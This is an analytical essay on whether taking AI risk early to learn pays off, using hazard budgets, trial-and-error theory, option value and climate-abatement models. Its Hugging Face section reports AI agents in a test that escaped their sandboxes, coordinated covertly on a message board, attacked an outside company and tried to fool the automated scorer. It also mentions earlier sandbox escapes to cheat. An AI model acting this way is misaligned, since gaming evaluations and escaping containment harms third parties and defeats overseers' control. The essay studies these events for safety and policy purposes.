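# Learning by building or learning by waiting: when is it worth taking AI risk early?

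## What must extra AI risk accepted early buy to be worth accepting?

Some researchers and developers believe that advanced artificial intelligence could cause an irreversible catastrophe, such as a permanent loss of human control over AI systems. Because development continues anyway, they disagree about when society should take this risk as well as how much of it to take. Supporters of "build to learn" think developers should build and study stronger systems soon, because they will learn from those systems how to make later, more dangerous ones safe. Others favor "wait to learn" because they expect time, research on existing systems and better institutions to provide much of that protection without the early exposure.

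The dispute became a policy question in 2026, when more than 1,000 employees of companies that build frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given date) asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing. Pacing means deliberately slowing the advance of AI capability without necessarily halting it. A week later, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed tentative rules. Anyone who writes such a rule has to judge what people would learn by going faster and what they would learn anyway.

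### Hazard and the risk budget

A hazard is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Economists have long described environmental disasters this way, and Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, does the same for AI. Hazards add up over time. A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year makes a cumulative hazard H of 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe within the year is then

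P = 1 − e^(−H) = 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent.

The answer is slightly below 12 percent because each month's danger applies only if all the earlier months went well. Cumulative hazard and probability are nearly equal when both are small, but the gap widens as the hazard grows. A cumulative hazard of 1.39 means a 75 percent probability, and doubling the hazard raises the probability only to 94 percent. Cumulative hazard is easier to plan with because you can add the totals for separate periods.

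A risk budget is a fixed limit on the cumulative hazard that a society or regulator will accept from AI. A budget of 0.10 caps the probability of catastrophe at about 9.5 percent. Capping the monthly hazard gives a much weaker assurance. In Gan's main scenario the cap is 0.0492 a month, and over the 30 months that development may take, that cap alone ensures only that the probability of catastrophe stays below about 77 percent.

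Front-loading means using a larger part of the risk budget early, in the hope of lowering the hazard later. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses the word in a nearly opposite sense, to mean doing safety research early with computing power that would otherwise serve customers. In its model, this lowers the probability of catastrophe by between 0.5 and 8.5 percentage points compared with a constant rule. Taking more risk early is the contested proposal, since few people would object to doing safety research early.

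### State hazard and step hazard

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks, which come from being in a situation, from step risks, which come from changing it. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* uses asteroids as an example of a state risk. An asteroid of a given size is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029, because the exposure lasts a year longer. The size of a step risk does not generally depend on how long the transition takes.

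For AI, state hazard builds up each month a model of a given capability exists or is in use. Step hazard comes with each advance to a stronger model, however long the advance takes. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) treats the creation of artificial superintelligence as a single step, after which total risk probably stops rising, either because the catastrophe has happened or because the new system can prevent other catastrophes. Gan instead assigns some step hazard to every gain in capability, because each involves training a model whose properties nobody yet knows.

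Suppose the current model carries a state hazard of 0.002 a month and the next advance carries a step hazard of 0.03. The total hazard is 0.01 + 0.03 = 0.04 if the developer advances after five months, and 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.05 after ten. If nobody learns anything in the meantime, delay only adds exposure. Gan proves a general version of this result. When safety research yields no knowledge, a developer who gives capability research a smaller constant share of computing power raises cumulative hazard. But if the ten months of work halve the step hazard, the total falls to 0.02 + 0.015 = 0.035, which is lower than the 0.04 from advancing after five months.

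The value of time depends on safety productivity, meaning how much a month of safety research lowers later hazard. It also depends on transfer, the share of safety knowledge gained on one model that still protects when a stronger model arrives. In Gan's scenario, a month of research at the usual level removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard, and transfer is full. He fitted that figure to other people's judgments about risk, and he says nobody has measured how much hazard safety research removes.

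### Four different things that people mean by "learning"

Much of the disagreement about learning comes from running together four processes that carry different dangers.

Building a stronger model lets developers observe behaviour that no existing model shows. But the advance carries a step hazard, and the more dangerous system that results has its own state hazard afterwards.

Researchers can study an existing model by testing it, looking inside it and trying out ways of controlling it. This adds little risk, because the model's state hazard is present whether or not anyone studies it. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) describes a regulatory scheme based on this kind of study. The regulator either releases a system immediately or first tries it in a sandbox, a restricted test setting, and then uses the results to decide whether to release or withdraw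 it.

Deploying a model widely exposes it to users, criminals and situations that testers did not think of. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, models how adoption reveals harm over two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance that a regulator finds out in the first period equals the rate of adoption, so half adoption gives an even chance and no adoption gives no chance.

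The remaining source is the passage of time. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society can learn about a technology's risks over time, and find that gradual adoption is best. Gans calls this assumption "lab learning" and models it as a fixed chance of discovering the harm in each period, whatever the level of adoption. Time helps only because it gives people outside the frontier companies a chance to work, including legislators, auditors, and software engineers repairing weak systems.

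Learning-by-doing here means safety knowledge or defensive skill gained by building, running and studying more capable systems. Learning-by-waiting means knowledge or defensive capacity gained from time, research on existing systems and institution-building, without advancing capability. Gans uses "learning by doing" to mean the wide adoption of a given technology, so applying his results to the building of stronger models would be a mistake.

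A pause is a period in which capability does not advance but research on existing models may continue. It stops the building of stronger models but none of the other three processes. In the best-known pause proposal, an open letter of 2023, the signatories asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to spend that time on shared safety protocols. They added that they did not mean "a pause on AI development in general". Gans quotes the letter and then describes it as a call for a pause on AI adoption, but its terms placed no limit on how fast companies could adopt GPT-4.

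How much people learn during a pause depends on what they do with it. Gan assumes that half of ordinary safety learning needs no dedicated computing power, since a laboratory learns from studying the models it has deployed. If all computing power goes to customers during the pause, learning continues at half its usual speed. If the power freed from capability research goes to safety research, learning runs at 2.16 times the usual speed. State hazard continues during the pause, but step hazard stops. In the same scenario, pausing for a year at the initial model adds about 0.028 to cumulative hazard if nobody learns anything, and about 0.018 if learning continues at the usual rate. The added hazard is small because the pause comes early, while the model is still fairly safe. A pause can also leave a compute overhang, in which computing power piles up and allows a fast jump in capability afterwards.

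### A two-period example

Suppose a society has a risk budget of 0.10 over two periods. An even plan carries a hazard of 0.05 in each period, which uses the budget exactly. A front-loaded plan accepts 0.07 in the first period because developers build and study stronger systems sooner. Whether that plan is worth it depends on how far the extra learning cuts the second period's hazard below 0.05.

| Plan | First period | Cut in second-period hazard | Second period | Total | Probability of catastrophe |
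|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.05 | none | 0.05 | 0.100 | 9.5% |
| Front-loaded | 0.07 | 10% | 0.045 | 0.115 | 10.9% |
| Front-loaded | 0.07 | 40% | 0.03 | 0.100 | 9.5% |
| Front-loaded | 0.07 | 60% | 0.02 | 0.090 | 8.6% |
| Even, with learning-by-waiting | 0.05 | 20% | 0.04 | 0.090 | 8.6% |

The extra 0.02 of risk taken early must reduce later risk by at least 0.02, or 40 percent of 0.05. A 60 percent cut would leave the society better off, but a 10 percent cut would put it over its risk budget, and by the time anyone discovered that the learning was poor, the early risk would already have been taken. If the planners think the two cuts equally likely, the average total risk is 0.1025, slightly over budget, so an even chance of success is not quite enough here.

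The example deliberately holds the second period's own danger at 0.05. If the extra 0.02 instead came from a step that the even plan would take later, the second period would no longer include that step or its hazard, and the totals would match even though nobody had learned anything. Bringing a step forward does not in itself reduce the total risk, and developers take the step without whatever protection the intervening months would have given them.

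None of these figures is an estimate, and estimates vary enormously. Gan cites a 75 percent probability of catastrophe from the AI Futures Project's worked example of full-speed development, a 25 percent probability of takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 from the forecasting group Samotsvety, and medians of 5 to 10 percent from surveys of AI researchers. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* rejects such numbers as a basis for government decisions. That objection is a serious problem for any particular budget. It matters less for the comparison between plans, which depends on ratios. If every hazard in the table were divided by ten, the break-even cut would still be 40 percent. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* reports similar behaviour in a far more detailed model, where rescaling the assumed probability of catastrophe changes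 the levels of risk but not the thresholds between policies.

### Subtracting what waiting would have taught

The 40 percent figure assumes that nobody learns anything between the periods under the even plan, which is too generous to front-loading. If time, research on existing models and institution-building cut second-period hazard by 20 percent under the even plan, as in the table's last row, that plan's total falls to 0.09. To match it, the front-loaded plan must cut second-period hazard by 60 percent, to 0.02. These factors account for 20 percentage points of that cut, so learning from the extra early risk must account for the other 40. That extra learning must therefore remove half of the 0.04 hazard that would have remained without it.

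In general, let e be the extra hazard accepted early and B the second-period hazard before any learning. Let w be the fraction of B that learning removes under the even plan, and c the fraction that it removes under the front-loaded plan. Front-loading lowers total hazard only if

(c − w) × B > e.

The only learning that counts is c − w, the learning that the early risk causes and that waiting would not have supplied. A discovery made on a new frontier model counts only if researchers would not have made it on older models before it was needed.

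Since c cannot exceed 1, front-loading in the example cannot lower the total hazard once waiting alone would remove 60 percent of the later hazard, however much we learn from the stronger models. A front-loaded plan can also fit the budget and still be worse than the even plan. If the later hazard is cut by 50 percent in all, the front-loaded plan totals 0.095, which is within the budget of 0.10 but above the even plan's 0.09. And w has to include everything learned under the even plan, which carries a hazard of 0.05 in its first period and may also involve building new models. If front-loading also displaces slower work, so that time contributes only 10 percentage points of the cut instead of 20, the early risk must contribute 50.

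This test counts the hazard to society as a whole. A company that counted only its own gains and risks could reach a different answer, because each laboratory in Gan's (2026) model of the race, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gains from arriving earlier and bears only part of the hazard its speed adds. The test also weighs AI hazard only against AI hazard, leaving out what people lose by waiting for AI's benefits. Bostrom (2026) focuses on that loss in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where he likens launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal.

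The same subtraction can reverse the answer in Gans's model, where the extra early risk comes from wide deployment. Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 per period at full adoption but has a 30 percent chance of also doing damage of 4, and the planner weights the second period at 0.9. Full adoption at once loses 0.2 on average in the first period. It also reveals for certain whether the technology is harmful, so the planner keeps it only if it is safe, which is worth 0.63. The total is 0.43, which is better than never adopting. The alternative is to wait one period while laboratory work tests for harm. If that work would detect a harmful technology 80 percent of the time, waiting is worth about 0.47 and is better than adopting at once. If the detection rate is 70 percent, waiting is worth only 0.39 and adopting at once is better. These results require that the planner can withdraw the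 technology after bad news, and a planner would still be in place to do so after the harms Gans mainly had in mind, such as lost jobs and misinformation.

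## Can people learn by trial and error when one error may be final?

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, in *Searching for Safety* (1988), made the best-known general case for learning by taking risks. He argued that risk-taking usually makes life safer, because people find out what is dangerous by trying things and get better at recovering when something goes wrong. He called this strategy resilience and contrasted it with anticipation, in which a central authority screens new activities beforehand to prevent errors. His main target was "trial without error", the demand that nobody introduce a technology before solving the problems it will create. A society that meets this demand gives up benefits, including gains in safety, that people could discover only by using the technology.

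*Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990), a review of Wildavsky's book, explains that he preferred resilience to anticipation unless people could both predict a danger well and know what to do about it. He also proposed a "rule of sacrifice", under which parts of a system must face risks, and sometimes fail, so that the whole can adapt. For instance, when a firm goes bankrupt, its competitors avoid the same mistake.

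Short thought Wildavsky went too far. Wildavsky reasoned that since society keeps getting safer while new hazards keep appearing, new things must bring more safety than danger. Short replied that many of these hazards were old ones that scientists had only just discovered, and that much of the monitoring that led to such discoveries might not have existed if governments had looked for trouble less actively. He added that sacrificing a part protects the whole only if the failure stays in that part, and that failures often spread in large systems with tightly linked parts.

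David Collingridge, who studied how societies control technology, described a related problem of timing in 1980. He observed that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but know too little about its harms to justify doing so (Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). By the time the harms are plain, change has become slow and expensive. Trial and error reveals the harms, but only as people use the technology, and the more they use it the harder it is to change. To limit the consequences of errors, Collingridge recommended keeping several technical options open, and he preferred many small units to a few very large ones.

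### Small failures and final ones

Earthquakes, epidemics and both world wars left survivors who could learn from them. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, argued that trial and error cannot work for a catastrophe that would end humanity or permanently curtail its potential, because nobody would have the chance to learn from the error. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had already conceded something close to this in *The Prophylactic Presidency*. They wrote that if the slightest error might spread through a whole system and cause catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the dangers from which they could not recover. The two sides therefore largely agree about final errors, but they still disagree about whether advanced AI will first produce smaller errors that people can learn from.

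People have often learned by trial and error with other technologies. In *Averting Catastrophe*, Morone and Woodhouse (1988) asked why toxic chemicals, nuclear power and other risky civilian technologies had caused no catastrophe in the United States, and found that people had learned a good deal from small failures. After farmers began using inorganic insecticides in the 1870s, beekeepers noticed that their bees were dying. Entomologists ran a test on a single tree, enclosing it and its bees in netting and spraying it as usual, and a high percentage of the bees died. By the 1890s agricultural experts were advising farmers not to spray until their trees had finished blossoming, and orchard owners quickly followed the advice.

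Morone and Woodhouse expected trial and error to work badly when an error can affect the whole globe, when nobody can undo the damage, or when evidence of harm comes late. Persuasive evidence against the insecticide DDT, for example, took about 25 years to accumulate. In the cases they studied, regulators learned from experience but also limited the damage an accident could do and tested for dangers in advance. Morone and Woodhouse admitted that the ecosystem had so far held up better than people could reasonably have expected. Small failures help prevent a large one only if they resemble it, they come well before it, and someone notices them and acts.

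### What people learned from the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must attack a piece of software and retrieve hidden data as proof. OpenAI had placed them in sandboxes that should have kept them off the internet and apart from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an unreleased research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol drove most of the activity, and the company had not applied the safeguards it uses for its public products.

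OpenAI let two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research investigate on its premises for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated on an improvised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many of these agents had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer. They attacked mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked.

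This looks like the kind of failure Wildavsky had in mind, since the damage was small and OpenAI learned a lot. Its staff found none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. They also found that unauthorized communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and they suspect the habit grew out of training agents to work in teams. In a follow-up evaluation, adding the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product could make the model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure.

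But OpenAI could have learned much of this without the break-in. An agent left the first message for other agents on May 12, and in late May an OpenAI team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who dealt with a server outage in early July did not realize how important these events were. Their security team closed one route and rebuilt the server, the tests resumed, and by July 8 the agents had a new message board. If OpenAI had instead learned by waiting, stopping the tests for a few weeks to read its own records, it would probably have found the cheating and the holes in the sandbox. The company also had a monitoring system that reads agents' written reasoning, but nobody was running such monitors on these tests. OpenAI later found that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

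Other small failures came before this one. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* notes that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, and that Anthropic had reported agents escaping from sandboxes to cheat on tasks.

Other lessons did require a capable model. Hundreds of agents divided up the work, and some ran experiments that would inform the group but were likely to ruin their own test results. METR judged that the agents reached several milestones that even very long-lived agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Researchers would have struggled to observe this in weaker models. But they needed only the model and a realistic test, and the attack on a real company added little. They might have learned as much with a better-sealed sandbox, although OpenAI had tested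 this one and thought it sound. The agents made OpenAI's small planned trial larger by escaping through flaws that nobody had known about.

The accident mostly made people more willing to act. OpenAI paused its largest planned training run and required monitoring when it trains or evaluates its more capable models with tools. For the most severe alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can confirm a false alarm within 30 minutes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) cited the break-in as one of two reasons for slowing down.

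Wildavsky's rule of sacrifice works only if people elsewhere in the system learn why the part failed, and the lessons of this attack were slow to reach anyone outside OpenAI. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* reported that the chief executive of Hugging Face, which had suffered the attack, had to ask OpenAI to release the details for others to study. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) describes OpenAI's president dodging journalists' questions two days after the company disclosed its involvement. OpenAI published its technical report five weeks later. The outside investigators could not query the main model, and their terms excluded the question of how the behaviour had arisen in training. That question matters a great deal for preventing the next incident, and the public has only OpenAI's account of it.

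### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists can put a value on learning before acting. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, separately analyzed irreversible decisions. Suppose planners are considering flooding a wild valley for a dam. If they may later learn more about what the valley is worth, leaving it alone has an extra benefit, called option value, because they can still act on what they learn. Planners who compare only the average benefits and costs of building today will overlook this benefit and build too many dams.

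Option value favors waiting only if people can get the information they need without taking the irreversible step. Robert Pindyck's *Investments of Uncertain Cost* (1993) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty on this basis. Suppose a power plant will be worth 100 and costs 20 to begin, then either 50 or 150 to finish, with equal chances. The average total cost is 120, so the project looks like a loss.

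If the company doesn't know how hard the plant is to build, which Pindyck calls technical uncertainty, it can find out only by starting work. It should start, because it can abandon the plant if the news is bad. It spends 20 for an even chance of gaining 50, an average profit of 5. But if it doesn't know the price of steel, which Pindyck calls input cost uncertainty, it will learn the price next year whether or not it has started. Waiting then gives an even chance of a profit of 30, an average of 15 before any discount for the delay.

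Supporters of "build to learn" treat the danger of AI mainly as the first kind of uncertainty, and supporters of "wait to learn" treat it mainly as the second. Climate economists are similarly divided. The plant analogy is limited in one respect, because a company that abandons a plant loses only what it has spent, whereas an AI developer may not be able to contain the damage from a failure by abandoning the project.

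For example, suppose a technology yields 10 a year if it is safe and loses 100 if it is dangerous, and the chance of danger is 20 percent. The planner considers only this year and next, and counts next year's results at 0.9 of their value. Full adoption this year is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12 on average. If the planner knows by next year whether the technology is safe, she will adopt it only if it is, which is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = 7.2 today.

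| Plan | This year | Next year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain in both years | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for free information that reveals the truth | 0 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Run a trial at 5 percent scale that reveals the truth | −0.6 | 7.2 | 6.6 |
| Run a trial that cannot be smaller than full scale | −12 | 7.2 | −4.8 |

A small trial is nearly as good as free information. It is better than waiting unless waiting has more than about a 92 percent chance of revealing the truth, so Wildavsky's advice is sound when trials are small and informative. The sandbox that Guerreiro and colleagues propose is meant to be such a trial. If only a full-scale trial is possible, the planner should abstain.

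The figure of 6.6 is correct only if the danger shrinks with the trial. Suppose a trial at 5 percent scale brings 5 percent of the benefit but could still cause the whole loss, as might happen if a single copy of a dangerous AI model escaped its developer's control. The trial is then worth 0.4 − 20 + 7.2 = −12.4. This is worse than the full-scale trial, which carries the same danger but brings the full benefit.

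The figure also depends on the trial revealing whether the technology is dangerous. If, as in Gans's model, the chance of detecting harm equals the rate of adoption, a 5 percent trial would miss a dangerous technology 95 times out of 100. A trial that found no harm would lower the chance of danger only from 20 percent to about 19. Full adoption next year would still lose on average, so the planner would abstain, and the trial would have lost 0.6 with no benefit. With these numbers, no rate of adoption in the first year is better than abstaining.

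### Three models of adoption under learning

Gans found that learning through use generally favors faster adoption, especially when society can reverse it, because slow adoption delays the detection of harm. His result depends on the size of the possible harm. In the earlier example of his model, the possible damage was four times the benefit per period, and adopting at once was better than never adopting. Here the possible loss is ten times the yearly benefit, and adopting at once is worse than never adopting.

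Acemoglu and Lensman favor gradual adoption because they assume that learning does not depend on adoption. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may eventually cause a disaster. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become, and some of those sectors cannot switch back.

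In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns from the absence of disaster. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a constant rate λ, so each quiet year multiplies the odds of danger by e^(−λ). If the chance of danger starts at 20 percent and λ is 0.3 a year, five quiet years reduce that chance to about 5 percent. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that they simplify by assuming the learning rate doesn't depend on adoption, but they argue that people can gradually recognize many misuses without widespread adoption.

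Sectors should then adopt the technology one after another, starting with those where it could do the least damage, and speed up only once society is fairly sure that no disaster is coming. A sector should adopt it when the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from a disaster that the sector could not reverse. Surprisingly, when potential damages are large, faster improvement in the technology can make slower adoption better.

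Suppose the new technology produces 20 percent more than the old one and, after a disaster, would do damage equal to 1.5 times its output. The discount rate is 5 percent and the old technology improves by 2 percent a year. If the new one improves by 3 percent a year, then under their formula a sector should adopt it once the yearly chance of an irreversible disaster falls below about 0.32 percent. If it improves by 4 percent, the threshold drops to 0.21 percent. It is lower because faster improvement makes a disaster more damaging and puts more of the benefits in the future, so a short delay gives up little.

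The model's falling odds of disaster are less reassuring about AI than they seem, because the model assumes that greater capability makes a disaster more damaging but not more likely. It therefore counts years without a disaster fully as evidence about a technology that will soon be much stronger. But if danger appears only above some level of capability, years spent below that level provide little evidence about it.

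Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model both learning by building and learning by waiting in *Technology Speed Limits*. In their model, a firm chooses how far to scale up a technology at each date and can never scale it back. It learns more as the scale rises and as time passes, and the two can interact because some side effects may become visible only after enough time at a large scale. The firm may know more than the regulator. It also has more reason to press ahead, because it gains more than its share if the technology is good or bears less of the harm if it is bad.

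They prove that an adaptive speed limit protects the regulator in the worst case at least as well as any other rule, whatever the firm privately learns. Under this rule, the regulator caps the scale allowed at each date and revises the cap as information arrives. If the number of possible scales is finite, it is also the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator will have no reason to abandon later. A firm that stays below the cap usually does so to keep the option of stopping if bad news comes, and the more cautious regulator values that option too. Their earlier *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) derived a tax on risky research and a quota on experiments from a model without learning-by-waiting.

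Koh and Sanguanmoo also consider what happens if the technology becomes safer over time, for instance because researchers find ways to reduce its harms. An adaptive speed limit is still the best rule, but waiting is then valuable because it makes the technology safer as well as better understood. They assume that safety improves no faster, and perhaps more slowly, at larger scales, because harms are then harder to mitigate.

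The regulator has to work out how high to set the cap, because the theorem does not determine it. The answer depends on how fast she would go if she controlled the technology herself, and so on what she expects to learn from scaling up and from waiting. The guarantee holds whatever extra the firm might know, but it takes the regulator's own way of learning as given. In the numerical example, she should set this year's cap at zero if she expects free and conclusive information next year, and at 5 percent if she expects to learn only from the 5 percent trial.

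## How does the source of learning change the best time to cut carbon emissions?

Climate economists have argued over a similar choice since the 1990s. Carbon dioxide accumulates in the atmosphere, so keeping its concentration below a ceiling leaves a roughly fixed total that people can still emit, called a carbon budget. Abatement, or cutting emissions below the level they would otherwise reach, costs money, but it should cost less once technology improves. Governments must decide how much to cut now and how much to leave until later. The best timing depends partly on whether better technology comes from the passage of time, from research or from the cutting itself.

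### Waiting for cheap technology or creating it

Wigley, Richels and Edmonds (1996), in *Economic and environmental choices in the stabilization of atmospheric CO2 concentrations*, argued for cutting emissions less early on and more later. Owners could run their existing power stations until they wore out, and carbon-free technology would be cheaper by the time they replaced them. Money spent later also costs less in present value. Because natural processes remove some carbon dioxide each year, cutting later also allows more total emissions under the same ceiling on atmospheric concentration. Lecocq, Hourcade and Ha Duong (1998) noted that many readers took this as a case for doing nothing, despite warnings against that reading.

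The other side doubted that clean technology would become cheap on its own. *The economics of changing course* (Grubb, Chapuis and Ha-Duong, 1995) reviewed evidence that energy technologies and systems adapt to outside pressure. If so, engineers make clean energy cheap because governments or customers demand it, and a government that waits for the price to fall may wait a long time. *Influence of socioeconomic inertia and uncertainty on optimal CO2-emission abatement* (Ha-Duong, Grubb and Hourcade, 1997) added that energy systems change slowly and that nobody yet knew how low the ceiling would have to be. If countries start late and then discover that they need a lower ceiling, they must scrap a lot of equipment quickly.

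The two sides were partly discussing different kinds of technological progress. Goulder (2004), in *Induced technological change and climate policy*, separates the progress that would happen without climate policy from the additional progress that a policy causes, which economists call induced technological change. Wigley and his colleagues considered only progress that would happen without policy, while their opponents were mostly interested in induced change.

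*8.4.5.2 Learning by Doing (LBD)*, a section of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2001 assessment, also distinguishes the timing of action from the timing of abatement. A government that redesigns its transport system today may see little fall in emissions for 20 years, but it has to start today if it wants the fall then. By one estimate in the assessment, a delay in slow-changing sectors such as transport would raise abatement costs in more flexible sectors in 2020 by 18 percent under a ceiling of 550 parts per million, about twice the preindustrial concentration, and by 150 percent under a ceiling of 450.

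Announcing a policy can count as early action. In a simulation Goulder describes, a US carbon tax of $25 a ton costs about a third less for the same total cut in emissions if the government announces it ten years ahead instead of imposing it by surprise. Energy firms adjust their research and investment as soon as they hear about the tax. The saving shrinks if they doubt that the government will impose it.

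### Goulder and Mathai's model

In *Optimal CO2 abatement in the presence of induced technological change* (2000), Lawrence Goulder and Koshy Mathai put both kinds of progress into one model. A planner must keep the concentration of carbon dioxide, S, below a ceiling from some future date onward, at the lowest total cost. At each date the planner chooses how much to abate, A. The cost of abatement, C(A, H), also depends on the stock of knowledge, H. Each further ton costs more to cut than the last, and more knowledge lowers the cost of cutting every ton.

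Schwoon and Tol (2006), in *Optimal CO2-abatement with socio-economic inertia and induced technological change*, restate the model before extending it. In simplified form, two equations describe how things change over time:

dS/dt = E − A − δS

dH/dt = αH + kΨ

In the first, E is what the world would emit without abatement and δ is the rate at which nature removes carbon dioxide. In the second, αH is autonomous growth, the knowledge that accumulates even without research spending or abatement, so it represents pure learning-by-waiting. Goulder and Mathai set α at 0.5 percent a year.

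The term kΨ is induced knowledge. When k is zero, all progress is autonomous, and when k is positive, the planner can also add to knowledge. In the research version, Ψ depends on how much the planner spends on R&D. In the learning-by-doing version, it depends on how much the planner abates, and abatement produces knowledge at no extra cost. Both versions have diminishing returns, so doubling R&D spending or abatement less than doubles the new knowledge.

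With the switch off, the planner abates until the next ton would cost τ, the carbon price. This price is the cost that one more ton of emissions adds to the rest of the plan, because later emissions must then be lower to stay under the ceiling. It rises each year by the discount rate plus the rate of natural removal, so the cheapest plan starts with small cuts and makes much larger ones later. In Schwoon and Tol's version, the price starts at about $3.90 per ton of carbon and reaches $100 around 2060.

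### Why research delays the cuts

Suppose the planner can now pay for research. The added knowledge will make each ton cheaper to cut later, which is a reason to cut more then. The carbon price also falls, because an extra ton emitted today will be cheaper to make up for. If the price rose instead, the planner would face a higher price and lower costs, and so would cut more at every date than the ceiling requires, which cannot be the cheapest plan.

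At the very first date, research has not yet produced anything, so the planner has only the knowledge that already exists. The lower carbon price is therefore the only thing that has changed. Writing C_AA for how steeply the cost of the next ton rises as abatement increases, the effect of research on initial abatement is

dA₀/dk = (dτ₀/dk) / C_AA,

which is zero or negative. The planner cuts less at the start and makes up the difference later with better technology.

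### Why learning by abating can point either way

When knowledge comes from abatement, cutting a ton today does two useful things. It saves room under the ceiling, which is worth τ, and it teaches people how to cut more cheaply. The value of the lesson is μΨ_A, where Ψ_A is the knowledge gained from one more ton of abatement and μ is what a unit of knowledge will save in future costs. At the first date, introducing this kind of learning changes abatement by

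dA₀/dk = (dτ₀/dk + μ₀Ψ_A) / C_AA.

The carbon price still falls because later abatement gets cheaper, which favors waiting, but the teaching value is positive and favors starting now. We cannot tell from theory alone which effect is larger.

A small example shows how the best time to cut can change. Suppose the world must cut emissions by 10 units over two periods. Cutting A₁ units in the first period costs A₁², and cutting A₂ units in the second costs A₂² times a weight. The weight is low if discounting and autonomous progress make later spending less burdensome. The table gives the first-period cut that minimizes total cost.

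| Weight on later costs | No induced learning | Research lowers later costs by 20% | Each unit cut early lowers later costs by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.00 | 1.67 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 5.00 | 4.44 | 4.51 |

Research delays some of the emissions cuts in both rows. Learning by abating moves some cuts earlier in the top row and later in the bottom row.

In the top row, the plan without learning leaves 8 of the 10 units for later. The lesson from cutting one more unit early is worth 1.6, because it makes all that later work cheaper. But learning also lowers the cost of cutting the last unit later from 4 to 3.2, which reduces the benefit of cutting it now by 0.8. Early cutting increases because the lesson is worth more than this reduction.

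In the bottom row, the plan already does half the work early. Only 5 units remain to benefit from another lesson, which is now worth 2.5. The earlier lessons have also halved the cost of the last unit cut in the second period, from 10 to 5, so moving some of the work into that period lowers the total cost. Learning-by-doing is a stronger argument for starting early when little would otherwise be done then and much would remain for later.

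### How large were the effects?

Goulder and Mathai ran their model with a ceiling of 550 parts per million by 2200. Goulder reports that induced progress lowered the total cost of abatement by about 30 percent. That figure is weak evidence about the real world because, according to Schwoon and Tol, he and Mathai had chosen the strength of learning to produce roughly that saving in the research version. How the saving varies with the ceiling is more informative. It drops to 7 percent under a loose ceiling of 838 parts per million and rises to 51 percent under a strict one of 350. When the planner has no ceiling and weighs the cost of abatement against climate damage, research lowers costs by only 2.3 percent.

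The effect on timing was very slight. Learning by abating raised initial abatement in nearly all of their simulations, sometimes by a large percentage, but from a small base. The plans with a ceiling cut emissions by only about 0.8 percent in the first year. The one exception they reported was the 350 ceiling, where learning lowered initial abatement by 8.9 percent. Such a strict ceiling requires a lot of early cutting anyway, as in the bottom row of the example.

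Learning by abating and research both save less when knowledge also grows on its own. When Schwoon and Tol reran the model with no autonomous growth in knowledge, learning by abating saved 42 percent of total costs. It saved 35 percent with autonomous growth of 0.5 percent a year, and 29 percent with growth of 1 percent. The savings from research fell from 32 percent to 23 and then 15. Planners who ignore what they would have learned by waiting will therefore overestimate the value of both research and experience.

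### What later models changed

Goulder and Mathai assumed that the world can change its level of abatement at any speed without extra cost. Schwoon and Tol added a cost that grows with the square of the change in abatement from one period to the next. They calibrated it to the slow turnover of energy equipment. Cars and refrigerators last at least ten years and power stations 30 to 50, so replacing them quickly means scrapping equipment that still works.

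The penalty leads the planner to start with more abatement, to avoid an expensive rush later. With the penalty, the source of learning has little effect on abatement in the early decades. Research delays initial abatement only half as much as in the original model, and learning by abating, which raised initial abatement in that model, now leaves it almost unchanged. Learning by abating even lowers initial abatement when learning is twice as strong, when the discount rate is low or when there is no autonomous progress. Because the planner already cuts a lot early, further learning brings less benefit, while the learning already gained makes it more attractive to postpone abatement. Learning by abating still saves 32 percent of total costs, almost as much as without the penalty.

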